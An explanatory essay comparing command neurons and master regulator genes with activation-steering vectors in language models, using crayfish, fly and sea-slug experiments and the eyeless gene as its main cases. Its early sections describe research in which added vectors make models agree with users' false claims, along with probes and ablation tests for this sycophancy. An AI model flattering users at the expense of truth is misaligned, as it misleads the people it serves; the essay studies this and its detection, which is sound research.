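# Command Neurons and Master Regulator Genes as Analogies for Behavioral Switches in Networks

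## Triggers, programs and the experiments that tell them apart

A command neuron is a nerve cell whose firing starts a complete behavior, such as walking or an escape jump. A master regulator gene is a gene that biologists place at the head of the process that builds an organ or a type of cell. Much of the evidence for both ideas comes from experiments in which switching on a small part of a large network produces a large, organized result. Researchers now get similar results from language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, by adding a single list of numbers to a model's internal activity.

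In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) aimed a laser at a fruit fly's neck to stimulate one pair of neurons, called DNp09, for five seconds at a time. The fly walked forward, so activating two cells was enough to start coordinated movement in six legs. In *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995) switched on the gene *eyeless* in larval tissue that normally becomes legs, wings and antennae, and the adult flies had eyes on those body parts.

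The language-model case concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of truth. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used questions that their model, Qwen3-30B, answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For example, a user might say he believes 18 − 12 is 5 and ask what the model thinks. Without intervention, the model almost never agreed with such errors. Adding one vector to its activations made it do so far more often, but barely changed how often it agreed with correct claims.

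The pair of neurons, the gene and the vector are each a *control point*, a part that switches a whole behavior or structure on or off when manipulated. What can we learn about a behavior from its control point?

One answer is that the behavior is a single thing located at the control point. In a language model, sycophancy would then be a *unified feature*, a single internal variable that represents the trait and that all its expressions depend on.

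A more modest answer is that the control point is a *trigger*, which starts a behavior but doesn't contain its details. Those details lie in a *program*, the coordinated set of downstream processes that produces the behavior. Pressing a light switch, for example, is enough to light the room, but you couldn't tell from the switch whether the lamp is a chandelier or a bare bulb. On a different circuit, the same switch would start a fan.

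The remaining answer is that many parts produce the behavior jointly, and the control point is one of them. It stands out because an experimenter happened to manipulate it, or because changing it also changes many of the others.

Two of these views can be held at once, about different levels of the same system. Feng, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed control of motor circuits for backward walking in Drosophila*, studied the moonwalker neurons, a small set of cells that make a fly walk backward. They found that these neurons act on several dozen kinds of cell in the leg circuits. One kind drives the power stroke of the hind legs, and another lifts the legs to begin the next step. They still class the moonwalker neurons as command-type cells, and conclude that such cells can work through distributed control downstream.

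### Neurons, genes and activation vectors

A fly's central nervous system consists of a brain and a ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. Sensory neurons bring signals in, motor neurons drive muscles, and *interneurons* connect neurons to other neurons. A *descending neuron* has its cell body in the brain and sends its output through the neck to the nerve cord. DNp09 and the moonwalker neurons are both descending neurons. Braun and colleagues use a count of about 1,300 descending neurons in the adult fly, compared with more than a million in the human pyramidal tract alone. Because so few cells carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, they are an obvious place to look for control points. Cande, Namiki and colleagues developed a method for activating individual descending neurons in freely moving flies (*Optogenetic dissection of descending behavioral control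 in Drosophila*, 2018).

In the nerve cord, many of these signals reach *central pattern generators*, circuits that produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. In a common design, two groups of cells inhibit each other. While the first group fires, it silences the second. When its firing slows, the second group starts firing and silences the first. If one group bends a leg and the other straightens it, the circuit turns a steady signal, carried from the brain by a descending neuron, into a series of steps.

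Researchers usually fire chosen neurons by *optogenetic activation*. They breed flies in which only those cells make a light-sensitive channel protein. Light opens the channel, charged particles flow into the cell, and the cell fires. Other light-sensitive channels silence a cell instead, so researchers can run both tests on one type of neuron, as in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*.

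The cells of an animal carry almost the same set of genes and differ in which ones are active. A *transcription factor* is a protein that binds to DNA and raises or lowers the activity of other genes. Some of those genes code for further transcription factors, and together these influences form a *gene regulatory network*. *Eyeless* codes for a transcription factor. Halder and colleagues estimated that more than 2,500 genes take part in building a fly's eye, and they held that *eyeless* controls all of them, directly or indirectly. Their experiment used *imaginal discs*, pockets of cells in the larva that each become a particular part of the adult, such as a leg, a wing or an eye. Switching a gene on in a tissue where it is normally off is called *ectopic expression*.

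A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the *activation vector*. The vector passes through a stack of *layers* (64 in Qwen 3 32B), each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the *residual stream*. Because each layer adds to this total instead of replacing it, anything an experimenter adds partway through also becomes part of the input to later layers. In this respect the added vector resembles the stimulated neuron. In both cases the experimenter intervenes once and the rest of the network computes the response.

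Activations change with every input, but the model's weights, which are set during training, stay fixed while it runs. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, and its effects last because it changes the weights. Adding a vector doesn't change them, so the effect stops when the researcher stops adding it.

Researchers usually compute the vector, called a *trait direction*, by averaging the activations over responses that show a trait and subtracting the average over responses that do not. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) used 100 questions for this, each with a sycophantic and a truthful answer. The "persona vectors" method automates the process, starting from a description of the trait in ordinary words.

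### Adding and removing a direction

Two operations on activations recur in this literature. The first is *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction:

h' = h + a v

Here h is the activation vector at some layer, v is the trait direction, a is a number that the researcher chooses, and h' is what the model carries forward. The second is *ablation*, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

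h' = h − (h·u) u

In this formula, u is the unit vector along v, which is v divided by its length. The dot product h·u multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, which gives the distance h extends along u.

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Let h = (2, 1, 5) and v = (3, 4, 0). The length of v is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and h·u = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with a = 2 gives h' = (2 + 6, 1 + 8, 5) = (8, 9, 5). The distance along u increases from 2 to 12, and the third entry does not change because the third entry of v is 0. Ablation gives h' = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6, 5) = (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose distance along u is 0.

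Negative steering and ablation can both weaken a trait, but ablation only removes the activation's component along u, while negative steering can push it past zero, toward the opposite of the trait. With a = −2, the example becomes (−4, −7, 5), whose component along u is −8. A coefficient of −0.4 would match ablation for this h, but it would overshoot or fall short for an activation that started with a different component along u. If a model stops flattering users under a strong negative push, that does not show that the direction is necessary for flattery, because the push does more than remove the component.

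The size of the coefficient a also means very little on its own. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, scaled their vectors to length one and used coefficients of about 2,000 on one model and 200 on another, whose activations are smaller at the layer in question. Vennemeyer and colleagues left their vectors at their natural length and called a coefficient of 4 a strong intervention. If the coefficient is too large, the model stops producing coherent text. At 500, a vector for the role "Pacifist" made Qwen 3 32B just repeat a phrase about the truth being the truth.

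### Four kinds of evidence

All three views predict that activating a control point will produce the behavior, so a successful activation does not show which view is correct. Telling them apart also requires recording the control point's activity, removing it and varying the context.

*Recording* means measuring a part's activity without changing it. When Braun and colleagues stimulated DNp09, they also recorded from other descending neurons and saw many become active. Most of these neurons showed similar activity when the fly walked spontaneously. This fits the view that many neurons contribute to walking, but recording alone cannot show which cells cause walking and which are merely active during it. In language models, researchers usually record with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations. Probes detect sycophancy well. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy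 in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports scores above 0.90 in two models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites earlier work by Genadi and colleagues, whose probe detected sycophancy in the activations but gave a direction that was of limited use for steering it.

*Activation* can show *sufficiency*, meaning that switching the part on produces the behavior under the test conditions. This needs a control, because a network may react to any disturbance. Braun and colleagues shone the same light on flies without the light-sensitive channel and saw no reliable behavior. Kelkar and colleagues, who were trying to make models less sycophantic, compared their vectors with ten random ones of equal strength. On Gemma 2 27B, the random vectors did almost nothing. On Qwen 3 32B, they also lowered the sycophancy score, by widely varying amounts, and the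 effects of the chosen role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Some of the apparent control over sycophancy in Qwen 3 32B may therefore be a general sensitivity to disturbance.

Screens that activate different sets of neurons also create a selection effect, because they find single control points where they exist but give little idea of how much of an animal's behavior has one. *The Drosophila Split Gal4 System for Neural Circuit Mapping* reports that the screen that found the moonwalker neurons covered 3,460 fly lines, each allowing a different set of cells to be manipulated, and that activation produced backward walking in four of them.

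*Removal* tests *necessity* by checking whether the behavior disappears without the part. Feng and colleagues describe flies that cannot back away from an obstacle when their moonwalker neurons are silenced. A cell that is both sufficient and necessary for a behavior is a command neuron in the strict sense, but it is only *command-like* if nobody has shown that it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. In *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, activating either of two types of descending neuron, oDN1 and BDN2, started forward walking, but silencing had an effect only for BDN2, possibly because other cells can do the work of oDN1 when it is silent. If so, a removal that has no effect does not show that the part plays no role.

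A successful removal can also mislead, because a part can be necessary without being the switch, as a bulb is for lighting a room. Flies with a defective *eyeless* gene have small eyes or none, but Halder and colleagues noted that this shows only that eye development requires the gene. They needed ectopic expression to argue for anything stronger.

*Change of context* repeats the same activation in different surroundings. Braun and colleagues did this by cutting off the flies' heads, which leaves the nerve cord alive and the severed ends of the descending neurons still responsive to light. Stimulating the moonwalker neurons still produced backward walking, but stimulating DNp09 made the flies contract their abdomens instead of walking forward. So DNp09's direct signals to the nerve cord are not enough to produce walking. Similarly, *The morphogen Decapentaplegic employs a two-tier mechanism*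 reports that when researchers switched *eyeless* on across the upper part of the wing disc, light-sensing cells formed only near one boundary within it. Biologists call what is missing *competence*, the state that lets a cell or tissue respond to a trigger with the program in question.

Changing the context cannot by itself show which part of the surroundings mattered. Decapitation, for example, removes the other descending neurons and every sense organ on the head at the same time. Braun and colleagues tried a gentler method, silencing the other descending neurons with light, but it would have reached only a fraction of them, and it made the flies groom.

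Baez and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models. They built one vector from conversations in which the model gave way on a fact and another from conversations in which it gave way on an opinion, then tried each vector on the other kind of conversation. In Gemma 3 12B the swap made little difference, as expected if a single feature lay behind both. In Llama 3.1 8B the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59%, while the factual vector changed it by only 19%. Sycophancy in Llama therefore looks like two separate traits, though Baez and colleagues warn that incidental differences between the two sets of conversations may account for some of the gap.

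## The case that one neuron can command a behavior

The term "command neuron" comes from work on crayfish swimmerets, the paired paddles under the animal's abdomen. In *Interneurons commanding swimmeret movements in the crayfish* (1964), Wiersma and Ikeda separated fine bundles of fibers from the nerve cord and stimulated them electrically. Bundles from certain places in the cord made the swimmerets beat in their normal sequence, from the rear pair forward. *Command Interneurons in the Crayfish Central Nervous System* (Atwood and Wiersma, 1967) later summarized the work, reporting that five fibers could start the beat when stimulated at around 30 pulses a second and that others suppressed it. Edwards, in *Excitation and Habituation of Crayfish Escape*, also traces the term to the swimmeret circuit. Some later accounts instead say that the 1964 paper was about the tail-flip, the crayfish's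 escape response, which Wiersma also studied.

The fibers did not supply the rhythm. Hughes and Wiersma, in *The Co-ordination of Swimmeret Movements in the Crayfish*, had already seen swimmerets beating in an abdomen isolated from the rest of the animal. Once the pulses exceeded a minimum rate, raising the rate further had little effect on the beat. Steady, unpatterned input at one small site was enough to start an organized movement in many limbs.

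A bundle can contain more than one active fiber, so several cells might have been acting together. A 1966 experiment removed this doubt for the muscles that hold the crayfish's abdomen in position. The researchers exposed the same fiber at two points along the nerve cord and confirmed that a pulse started at either point arrived at the other. Stimulating the fiber at both points at once had no more effect than stimulating it at one, as expected if a single cell was responsible. That cell influenced at least 120 of the neurons that run out to the muscles.

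Atwood and Wiersma looked for more such cells in the two cords that connect the crayfish's brain to the rest of its nervous system. They glued each animal to a frame by its shell, left its limbs free, and split the cords into smaller and smaller strands, often down to a single fiber. They counted a fiber as a command fiber only if it lay in the same place in several animals and produced a specific movement when stimulated at a low rate. They required a low rate because stimulating any fiber faster made it more likely to produce some movement.

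The fiber Atwood and Wiersma found most often, CM 4, had different effects when stimulated at different rates. At two pulses a second, the last pair of legs moved backward. At four, the swimmerets also moved back and the abdomen slowly bent. At ten, the claws rose into a defensive posture, and from about fifteen the swimmerets began to beat. Atwood and Wiersma thought CM 4 was probably one of the fibers from the 1964 experiments. If so, a fiber known for one movement could produce several others.

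They wrote that calling a cell a command fiber "signifies only that its activity calls into play a readily recognizable behavioural act". They made no general claim about how such cells excite the motor neurons, and they noted that little was known about when the cells fire in a freely behaving animal.

### From a touch to a tail-flip

The crayfish tail-flip is the best evidence for the command view. Two pairs of giant neurons run along the crayfish's nerve cord. The medial giants respond mainly to stimuli at the head and throw the animal backward, while the lateral giants respond mainly to touch at the rear and throw it upward and forward. The review *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* (2022) describes how Wiersma stimulated each of the four giant fibers separately in 1938. A single pulse to any of them made the tail muscles contract.

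Researchers have since mapped the lateral giant's circuit almost completely. A sharp tap or a sudden movement of water bends sensory hairs on the tail, and sensory neurons carry the signal into the nerve cord. The signal then reaches the lateral giant by two routes. The sensory neurons excite the giant directly through electrical synapses, junctions where current flows from one cell into the next. They also excite a group of interneurons through chemical synapses, which are slightly slower, and those interneurons excite the giant. In an adult crayfish the direct route is too weak to fire the lateral giant, so it fires only when excitation from the interneurons adds to the direct excitation. The signals have to arrive almost together to add up, so a sudden tap can fire the lateral giant but a gradual push usually does not.

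The lateral giant usually fires just once. Its spike passes through electrical synapses to the motor giant neurons, which drive the flexor muscles in the front part of the abdomen. It also excites the segmental giant neurons, which recruit more motor neurons for the same muscles. About 4 milliseconds after the tap, the abdomen starts to fold, pitching the animal up and forward. The spike also sets off an inhibition that keeps the lateral giant from firing again for tens of milliseconds. Without this inhibition, the rush of water over the sensory hairs during the flip could trigger another flip.

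The swimmeret fibers needed a continuing train of pulses, but Edwards points out that one spike in a giant neuron is enough to trigger the entire escape. He adds that such findings supported the hierarchical account of animal decisions published in 1951 by Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the modern study of animal behavior. The circuit fits that account because many sensory paths converge on the lateral giant, the paths to the muscles fan out from it, and whether the cell reaches its threshold determines whether the animal makes this kind of flip.

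The cell was also unusually easy to study. Its fiber is about a tenth of a millimeter across in an adult, so researchers can see it under an ordinary microscope and find the same cell in every animal. The abdominal part of the nerve cord survives for hours in salt solution. When repeated taps stopped producing tail-flips, researchers could trace much of the change to weakening synapses between the sensory neurons and the interneurons. This was one of the earliest cases of tying a simple form of learning to particular connections.

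There is also evidence that the crayfish's own nervous system regulates escape at the lateral giant. This matters because artificial stimulation alone might exaggerate a cell's importance. A crayfish is less likely to make this kind of tail-flip while it is feeding. Krasne and Lee found that feeding apparently reduces transmission of signals to the lateral giants without affecting the sensory and motor networks themselves. They suggested that the control acts there because these cells serve only this type of escape, so suppressing them doesn't affect other behavior. *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* describes a related inhibition that descends from the brain and raises the lateral giant's threshold, though a strong enough stimulus can still overcome it.

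The "one neuron" in this example is, strictly speaking, a chain of neurons. Each segment of the abdomen has its own lateral giant cells, and electrical synapses couple each cell to the next in line so tightly that a spike runs down the chain as if along a single fiber. The left and right chains are coupled too. When Wiersma stimulated one near the brain, he recorded two spikes farther down the cord.

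The crayfish also has an escape circuit that uses no giant neurons. This circuit typically takes around 200 milliseconds to respond to a touch, but it can send the animal in different directions, whereas the giant-neuron flips are much the same each time. In one experiment, juvenile crayfish attacked by dragonfly nymphs escaped in 44–50% of the attacks that triggered a giant-neuron flip and in 20% of those that triggered a flip without the giants. A crayfish without its lateral giants would therefore lose one fast and valuable form of escape but could still escape in other ways. Whether these cells are necessary depends on whether the behavior is defined as that particular flip or as escape in general.

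### A definition and a test

By the 1970s, researchers were calling many kinds of cell command neurons. In *The command neuron concept*, Kupfermann and Weiss (1978) objected that most researchers did so simply because stimulating the cell produced some response. Kupfermann and Weiss thought the term implied that the cell plays a critical part in a behavior the animal performs naturally.

Kupfermann and Weiss's doubts had grown out of their own work on the metacerebral cell of *Aplysia*, a sea slug. This giant neuron releases serotonin, and it looked like an ideal command neuron, as they recalled in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990). It reportedly connected to a great many other cells, with different effects on different ones, and even sent fibers to muscles. But stimulating it never produced any behavior. It proved to be a modulatory cell, which changes activity already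 under way and has little or no effect by itself.

Meanwhile, other researchers reported that the corresponding cells in related species could evoke behavior. For example, *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how Gillette and Davis identified a metacerebral cell that triggers rhythmic feeding in the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*. Some authors were calling all these cells command neurons, although the one in *Aplysia* could not start a behavior despite its wide connections.

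Kupfermann and Weiss proposed to reserve the term for a neuron that is both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behavior. Their test has three parts:

1. Record the neuron while the animal receives a particular stimulus and performs a well-specified behavior.
2. Remove the neuron and check that the stimulus no longer produces the behavior.
3. Fire the neuron in its normal pattern and check that the complete behavior follows.

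The recording shows whether the neuron is active at the right time and supplies the firing pattern that the experimenter must reproduce in the third part. For example, stimulating the crayfish fiber CM 4 moves the legs at one firing rate and the swimmerets at another, so a researcher who does not know its natural rate cannot tell which of these movements it normally produces, if any.

They also defined terms for behaviors that several cells start together. If a group of neurons passes the test but no member passes alone, the group is a *command system*. A member that produces part of the behavior when fired in its normal pattern is a *command element*. One that produces nothing alone but changes what the others produce is a *modulatory element*. The metacerebral cell of *Aplysia* could at most be a modulatory element.

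### Which cells meet the definition

The swimmeret fibers that gave rise to the term would probably not qualify, because any one of five fibers can start the beat, so removing one would be unlikely to abolish it. The five together might still qualify as a command system. The lateral giant is a much better candidate, if the behavior is defined as the specific tail-flip it produces.

In other animals, the evidence often covers only part of the test. *Control of a fixed action pattern by single, central neurons* describes a pair of neurons called CeW in a sea slug that escapes by swimming. The cells fire in bursts just before each bend of the body, and briefly stimulating one of them produces one or more complete cycles of bending. These results address the recording and stimulation parts of the test but do not show that the slug needs the cells to swim.

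*A neural command circuit for grooming movement control* applies Kupfermann and Weiss's terms to the neurons that make a fruit fly clean its antennae. The circuit contains at least three classes of neuron, and activating any one of them produces grooming. When the researchers blocked the output of the descending neurons, activating sensory neurons in the antennae still made flies groom, so the descending neurons are only command-like. The aBN1 neurons and some aBN2 neurons came closer to the full definition. The researchers did not call them command neurons because they had not yet tested whether the cells fire when something moves the antennae.

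Kupfermann and Weiss themselves later reported a cell type that passes the test, though only for a small piece of behavior. *A Pair of Identified Interneurons in Aplysia that Are Involved in Multiple Behaviors* (Xin, Weiss and Kupfermann, 1996) describes two neurons called CC5. A light touch to one side of the head excites the CC5 cell on that side, which then excites a motor neuron that shortens an artery. This shortening is one component of the animal's withdrawal from the touch. The researchers concluded that the CC5 cells are necessary and sufficient for that component. But the same cells contribute to several other behaviors that involve head movements, so a cell can pass the test for one action without being dedicated to it.

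Feeding in *Aplysia* has been harder to assign to a single cell. *The Complement of Projection Neurons Activated Determines the Type of Feeding Motor Program in Aplysia* (Evans, Barry and colleagues, 2021) discusses a neuron, CBI-2, that can trigger the movements of swallowing food. It does so only after repeated stimulation, and the first cycles are poorly defined. According to the paper, animals often activate several such neurons to start a behavior, so researchers need to ask what each one contributes.

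### The dispute over the definition

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 1978 paper with commentaries by other researchers and returned to the subject in 1986. Kupfermann and Weiss recalled that the discussion mostly concerned whether such a narrow definition was useful. Stein (1978) sided with the earlier researchers in *Defense of the Wiersma-Kennedy concept of the command neuron*. Zucker (1978) argued for greater rigor in the title of his commentary, writing that a more precise definition "reveals gaps in our evidence and limits to our models".

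The looser usage has one advantage. A researcher can claim only what the experiment supports, that stimulating a cell produces a recognizable act, and leave the cell's normal function open, as Atwood and Wiersma did. The word "command" becomes a problem when readers take it to mean more than that.

By 1986, one objection to the strict definition was that it excludes too much. Eaton and colleagues asked whether it fitted the Mauthner cell, a giant neuron that takes part in the rapid escape turn of fish. Goldfish can still escape after losing that cell. Weeks judged the concept "good in theory, difficult to justify in practice". Kien (1986), in *From command fibers to command systems to consensus*, asked whether any of these labels was still useful.

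The title of another commentary, *Do K & W criteria define only command neurons?*, raises the possibility that the definition may also include too much. Suppose only one motor neuron can shorten the *Aplysia* artery. Firing that neuron would shorten the artery, removing the neuron would abolish the shortening, and a recording would show the neuron active at the right moment. The neuron would meet all three criteria, even though it would only carry the signal to the muscle. So meeting the criteria can establish that a behavior depends on a cell without establishing that the nervous system selects the behavior there.

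In 1990 Kupfermann and Weiss conceded that their definition of a command neuron had problems, but noted that a number of researchers had found it useful. They thought people probably cited their 1978 paper mostly for its method, a clear way to examine what an individual neuron contributes to behavior. That is a more limited claim than that behaviors generally have command neurons, which they had never fully committed to. The 1978 paper had already warned that labeling a cell as a command neuron might interfere with the search for the complex causes of a behavior.

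### Why the idea still attracts researchers

Researchers still find cells that fit at least the weaker description. *Functional mapping of the molluscan brain guided by synchrotron X-ray tomography* describes a previously uncharacterized neuron in the pond snail *Lymnaea*. In a nervous system removed from the animal, exciting this cell with an electric current produced the nerve activity of feeding for as long as the current lasted. The researchers called the cell's role "command-like", which is consistent with the evidence from stimulation.

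Genetic tools let researchers search for such cells on a scale that Wiersma and Ikeda could not. *Acute Genetic Manipulation of Neuronal Activity for the Functional Dissection of Neural Circuits* describes a search in which different strains of fruit fly carried temperature-sensitive channels in different sets of neurons. The researchers changed the temperature and filmed what the flies did. Some strains jumped, groomed, beat their wings or laid eggs. One performed the entire feeding sequence, in which a fly extends its proboscis, spreads the tip, pumps and pulls the proboscis back in. Each result came from a whole set of neurons, so the researchers still had to narrow down which of them was responsible.

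The fly has roughly 1,300 descending neurons. Activating a single pair of them, DNp09, is enough to make it walk forward, although that pair also recruits other descending neurons.

Krasne and Lee predicted that dedicated cells would probably turn up in other animals too, wherever an animal needs to control one response selectively. A feeding crayfish, for example, suppresses the tail-flip but still needs its abdominal muscles for other movements. Inhibiting the motor neurons for those muscles would interfere with the other movements, whereas inhibiting the lateral giant prevents the flip without that interference.

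## The case that one gene can command the making of an organ

Kupfermann and Weiss defined a command neuron by what happens when researchers record it, remove it and fire it. At about the same time, the geneticist Susumu Ohno defined a master regulatory gene by its position, as a "gene that occupies the very top of a regulatory hierarchy" and that no other gene regulates. Chan and Kyba (2013), in *What is a Master Regulator?*, quote this definition and explain that it was part of Ohno's hypothesis about sex determination. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Master regulator genes and their impact on major diseases*, date it to 1978, but Ohno's chapter on the need for such genes, *The Number of Genes in the Mammalian Genome*, is in a book with a 1979 copyright.

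Ohno's definition suits sex determination better than organ formation. Two embryos can inherit different genes, so a gene on a sex chromosome can determine sex just by being present. The cells of one embryo carry almost the same genes, so if a gene builds an eye in only one place, something must switch it on there and not elsewhere. If another gene's product does this, the eye gene does not meet the definition.

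Later researchers mostly dropped the requirement that nothing regulates the gene. They came to use "master regulator" for genes that can turn one type of cell into another when active in the wrong place, according to *LEAFY, a Pioneer Transcription Factor in Plants* (Yamaguchi, 2021). Cai and colleagues allow one master regulator to regulate another. They list the gene *mdm2* as the master regulator of p53, a protein that suppresses tumors, and p53 as a master regulator of many processes in the cell. They also apply the term to whole signaling pathways. *When everything is a master regulator, nothing is* (2025) argues that the term no longer has a clear meaning.

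### Turning fibroblasts into muscle

The best-known early conversion of one cell type into another involved MyoD, a gene for a transcription factor found in muscle. *Foxi2 and Sox3 are master transcription regulators* recounts that cloning experiments in frogs had already shown that a specialized cell keeps the full set of genes needed to make a whole animal. A fibroblast, a cell of connective tissue, therefore has all the genes that a muscle cell uses. Nobody knew how many of those genes an experimenter would have to switch on to turn a fibroblast into muscle.

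In *Expression of a Single Transfected cDNA Converts Fibroblasts to Myoblasts*, Davis, Weintraub and Lassar (1987) started with a line of mouse fibroblasts that the drug 5-azacytidine could turn into myoblasts, the cells that form muscle. The drug removes chemical marks from DNA, which can activate silent genes. It converted the cells so often that one gene, or a few neighboring ones, seemed likely to be responsible. If the drug activated any particular gene in one cell out of ten, for example, a change that needed three separate genes would occur in only one cell out of a thousand.

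The researchers looked for genes that were active in myoblasts but not in the original fibroblasts, and narrowed the search to three candidates. They put DNA copies of the candidates into untreated fibroblasts. One, MyoD, was enough to turn the cells into stable myoblasts. It also produced muscle in several other cell lines, though less readily.

This suggested that a single gene can specify a type of cell. The fibroblasts received only an active copy of one regulatory gene, and their own genes provided everything else needed to form muscle fibers. *The regulatory role of pioneer factors during cardiovascular lineage specification* describes a similar result for the gene *Pdx1*, which at high activity can convert other cells into the pancreatic cells that make digestive enzymes. Mice without *Pdx1* also have no pancreas. But each conversion produced one type of cell, and an organ needs many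 types in the right arrangement.

### Missing eyes in flies, mice and humans

Gehring (2002), in *The genetic control of eye development and its implications*, traces the phrase "master control gene" to Harold Weintraub, who used it for MyoD, and to Edward Lewis, who used it for *homeotic* genes, which determine which part of the body a segment becomes. Gehring's group had already switched on one homeotic gene, *Antennapedia*, throughout developing flies, which then grew legs in place of antennae.

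The first evidence about *eyeless* came from mutants. A fly mutation described in 1915 left some flies with no compound eyes and others with reduced ones, sometimes on only one side of the head. Mice with one copy of the gene damaged by a mutation called *Small eye* have reduced eyes. Mouse embryos with two damaged copies have no eyes or nose and suffer severe brain damage. People with one damaged copy of the human gene have aniridia, in which the iris is reduced or missing. Gehring also mentions two fetuses with both copies damaged, which had no eyes or nose and died before birth.

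Geneticists had identified the mouse and human gene as *Pax6* when Rebecca Quiring, a student of Gehring's, accidentally found its fly counterpart, which turned out to be *eyeless*. Halder and colleagues report that the fly and mammalian proteins are 94% identical in one of their two DNA-binding regions and 90% identical in the other. The similarity was a surprise because zoologists generally believed that insect and vertebrate eyes had evolved independently.

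Halder and colleagues concluded that *eyeless* acts early, upstream of four other genes in which mutations also reduce or eliminate the eyes. In flies with a mutation in any of the four, *eyeless* is still active in its usual pattern in the eye discs. If one of those genes switched *eyeless* on, a mutation in that gene should have disturbed the pattern.

Mutations in *Antennapedia* turn one body part into another, as one would expect if the gene determines which part forms. The *eyeless* mutations only removed the eye, so researchers still had to turn the gene on somewhere else to test whether it could command the making of an eye.

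### Growing eyes on wings, legs and antennae

Halder and colleagues did this with a two-part system that uses GAL4, a yeast protein that activates any gene behind a particular DNA sequence. One strain of flies made GAL4 in certain tissues. Another carried an extra copy of *eyeless* behind that sequence. When the two strains mated, their offspring switched on the extra copy wherever they made GAL4.

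To control where *eyeless* was active, Halder and colleagues tried about 20 strains in which the GAL4 gene had landed at different places in the genome and come under the influence of nearby DNA. Most crosses killed the offspring as embryos or young larvae, probably because *eyeless* was also active in many embryonic tissues. Only three crosses produced adult flies. The main results come from strain E132, which makes GAL4 in parts of the discs for the wings, legs, antennae and halteres (the small balancing organs behind a fly's wings). The researchers confirmed this pattern by crossing E132 with flies carrying a gene whose product shows up as a stain, so they knew in advance where extra eyes should appear.

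At 25 °C, every E132 fly that carried both parts of the system grew extra eye tissue. It appeared on the wings, antennae, halteres and all six legs, at sites that matched the stained regions. A second strain produced facets on both wings in every fly. A third strain made very little GAL4, in a small spot on the wing, and every fly had only red eye pigment there. The gene's effect could therefore fall between a whole eye and nothing.

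The better-developed eyes were largely complete. A fly's compound eye consists of *ommatidia*, small units that each have a lens and a set of light-sensing cells. A normal eye has about 800 ommatidia. One extra eye on a wing had about 350, with bristles between them. An eye on an antenna, examined in sections, had a cornea, the cells that form the lens, three kinds of pigment cell and a full set of light-sensing cells in their usual trapezoidal arrangement. The extra eyes had some defects, such as fused facets and unevenly spaced bristles, and those on the legs were generally smaller.

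The extra eyes also seemed to develop normally. In an ordinary eye disc, a groove called the morphogenetic furrow moves across the tissue, and the cells behind it turn into light-sensing cells in a fixed order. Halder and colleagues stained discs for a protein found in nerve cells. In the antennal part, they saw single stained cells at one edge of the new eye, followed by groups of three, five, seven and eight, the same sequence as in a normal eye. They inferred that the antennal tissue had probably formed its own furrow.

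They did not yet know whether the eyes worked. Gehring later reported recordings from 32 eyes on antennae, all of which responded electrically to light. Eight gave a completely normal response. The other 24 lacked the brief signals at the start and end of a flash that appear when the light-sensing cells are connected to the next neurons. The nerve fibers his group traced from an antennal eye led to the brain's antennal centers instead of its visual ones. The recordings show that the eyes could detect light, but not that the flies could see with them.

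### What Halder and colleagues claimed

Halder and colleagues called *eyeless* "the master control gene for eye morphogenesis", the process by which the eye takes shape. They said it was necessary and sufficient for making extra eyes, "at least in imaginal discs". They suggested that it might play this role throughout the animal kingdom, because the mouse version of the gene also produced eyes in flies, and worms and squid have related genes.

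Their evidence is much like what Kupfermann and Weiss's test requires for a command neuron. The gene becomes active in the future eye cells as soon as researchers can detect those cells, damaging it reduces or abolishes the compound eye, and activating it produces an eye. But the evidence from removal was incomplete because the mutations available in 1995 only weakened the gene. Earlier researchers had isolated mutations that apparently abolished its function, but those strains had been lost. The known mutations also left the ocelli, three simple eyes on top of a fly's head, unaffected.

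Complete loss of *eyeless* kills the fly, and Halder and colleagues pointed out that missing eyes alone would not. The gene must therefore have another function that the fly needs to survive, probably in its nervous system. In this respect it resembles the CC5 neurons of *Aplysia*, which can start one component of a withdrawal but also take part in other movements.

Even so, the experiment makes a stronger case for a control point than the crayfish's lateral giant does. The circuits and muscles for the tail-flip are already in place when the lateral giant fires, but a leg disc in which *eyeless* becomes active has to build an eye, with many kinds of cell in the right proportions and positions. A general disturbance might deform a leg, but it would be very unlikely to produce hundreds of correctly assembled facets. The product also depends on which gene the researchers switch on. *Antennapedia*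 turns antennae into legs, while *eyeless* turns parts of antennae into eyes.

The *eyeless* gene also overrode the fate of tissue that was already developing into a different organ, whereas MyoD overrode the fate of individual fibroblasts. The wing with the large extra eye was smaller than normal and had lost much of its rear portion, and in one antenna, eye tissue replaced most of the third segment. Only some regions of the discs can be converted in this way, and Gehring notes that wing tissue had occasionally turned into eye tissue without any added gene. These spontaneous changes helped encourage him to propose the experiment.

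Yamaguchi describes one way a single protein could override a cell's fate. A cell winds its DNA around proteins called histones, which keeps most transcription factors away from genes the cell is not using. *Pioneer factors* can bind to this packaged DNA and help open it, which lets other transcription factors in. Yamaguchi suggests that master regulators are good candidates for pioneer factors, because both can change what a cell becomes.

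### A switch for 2,000 genes

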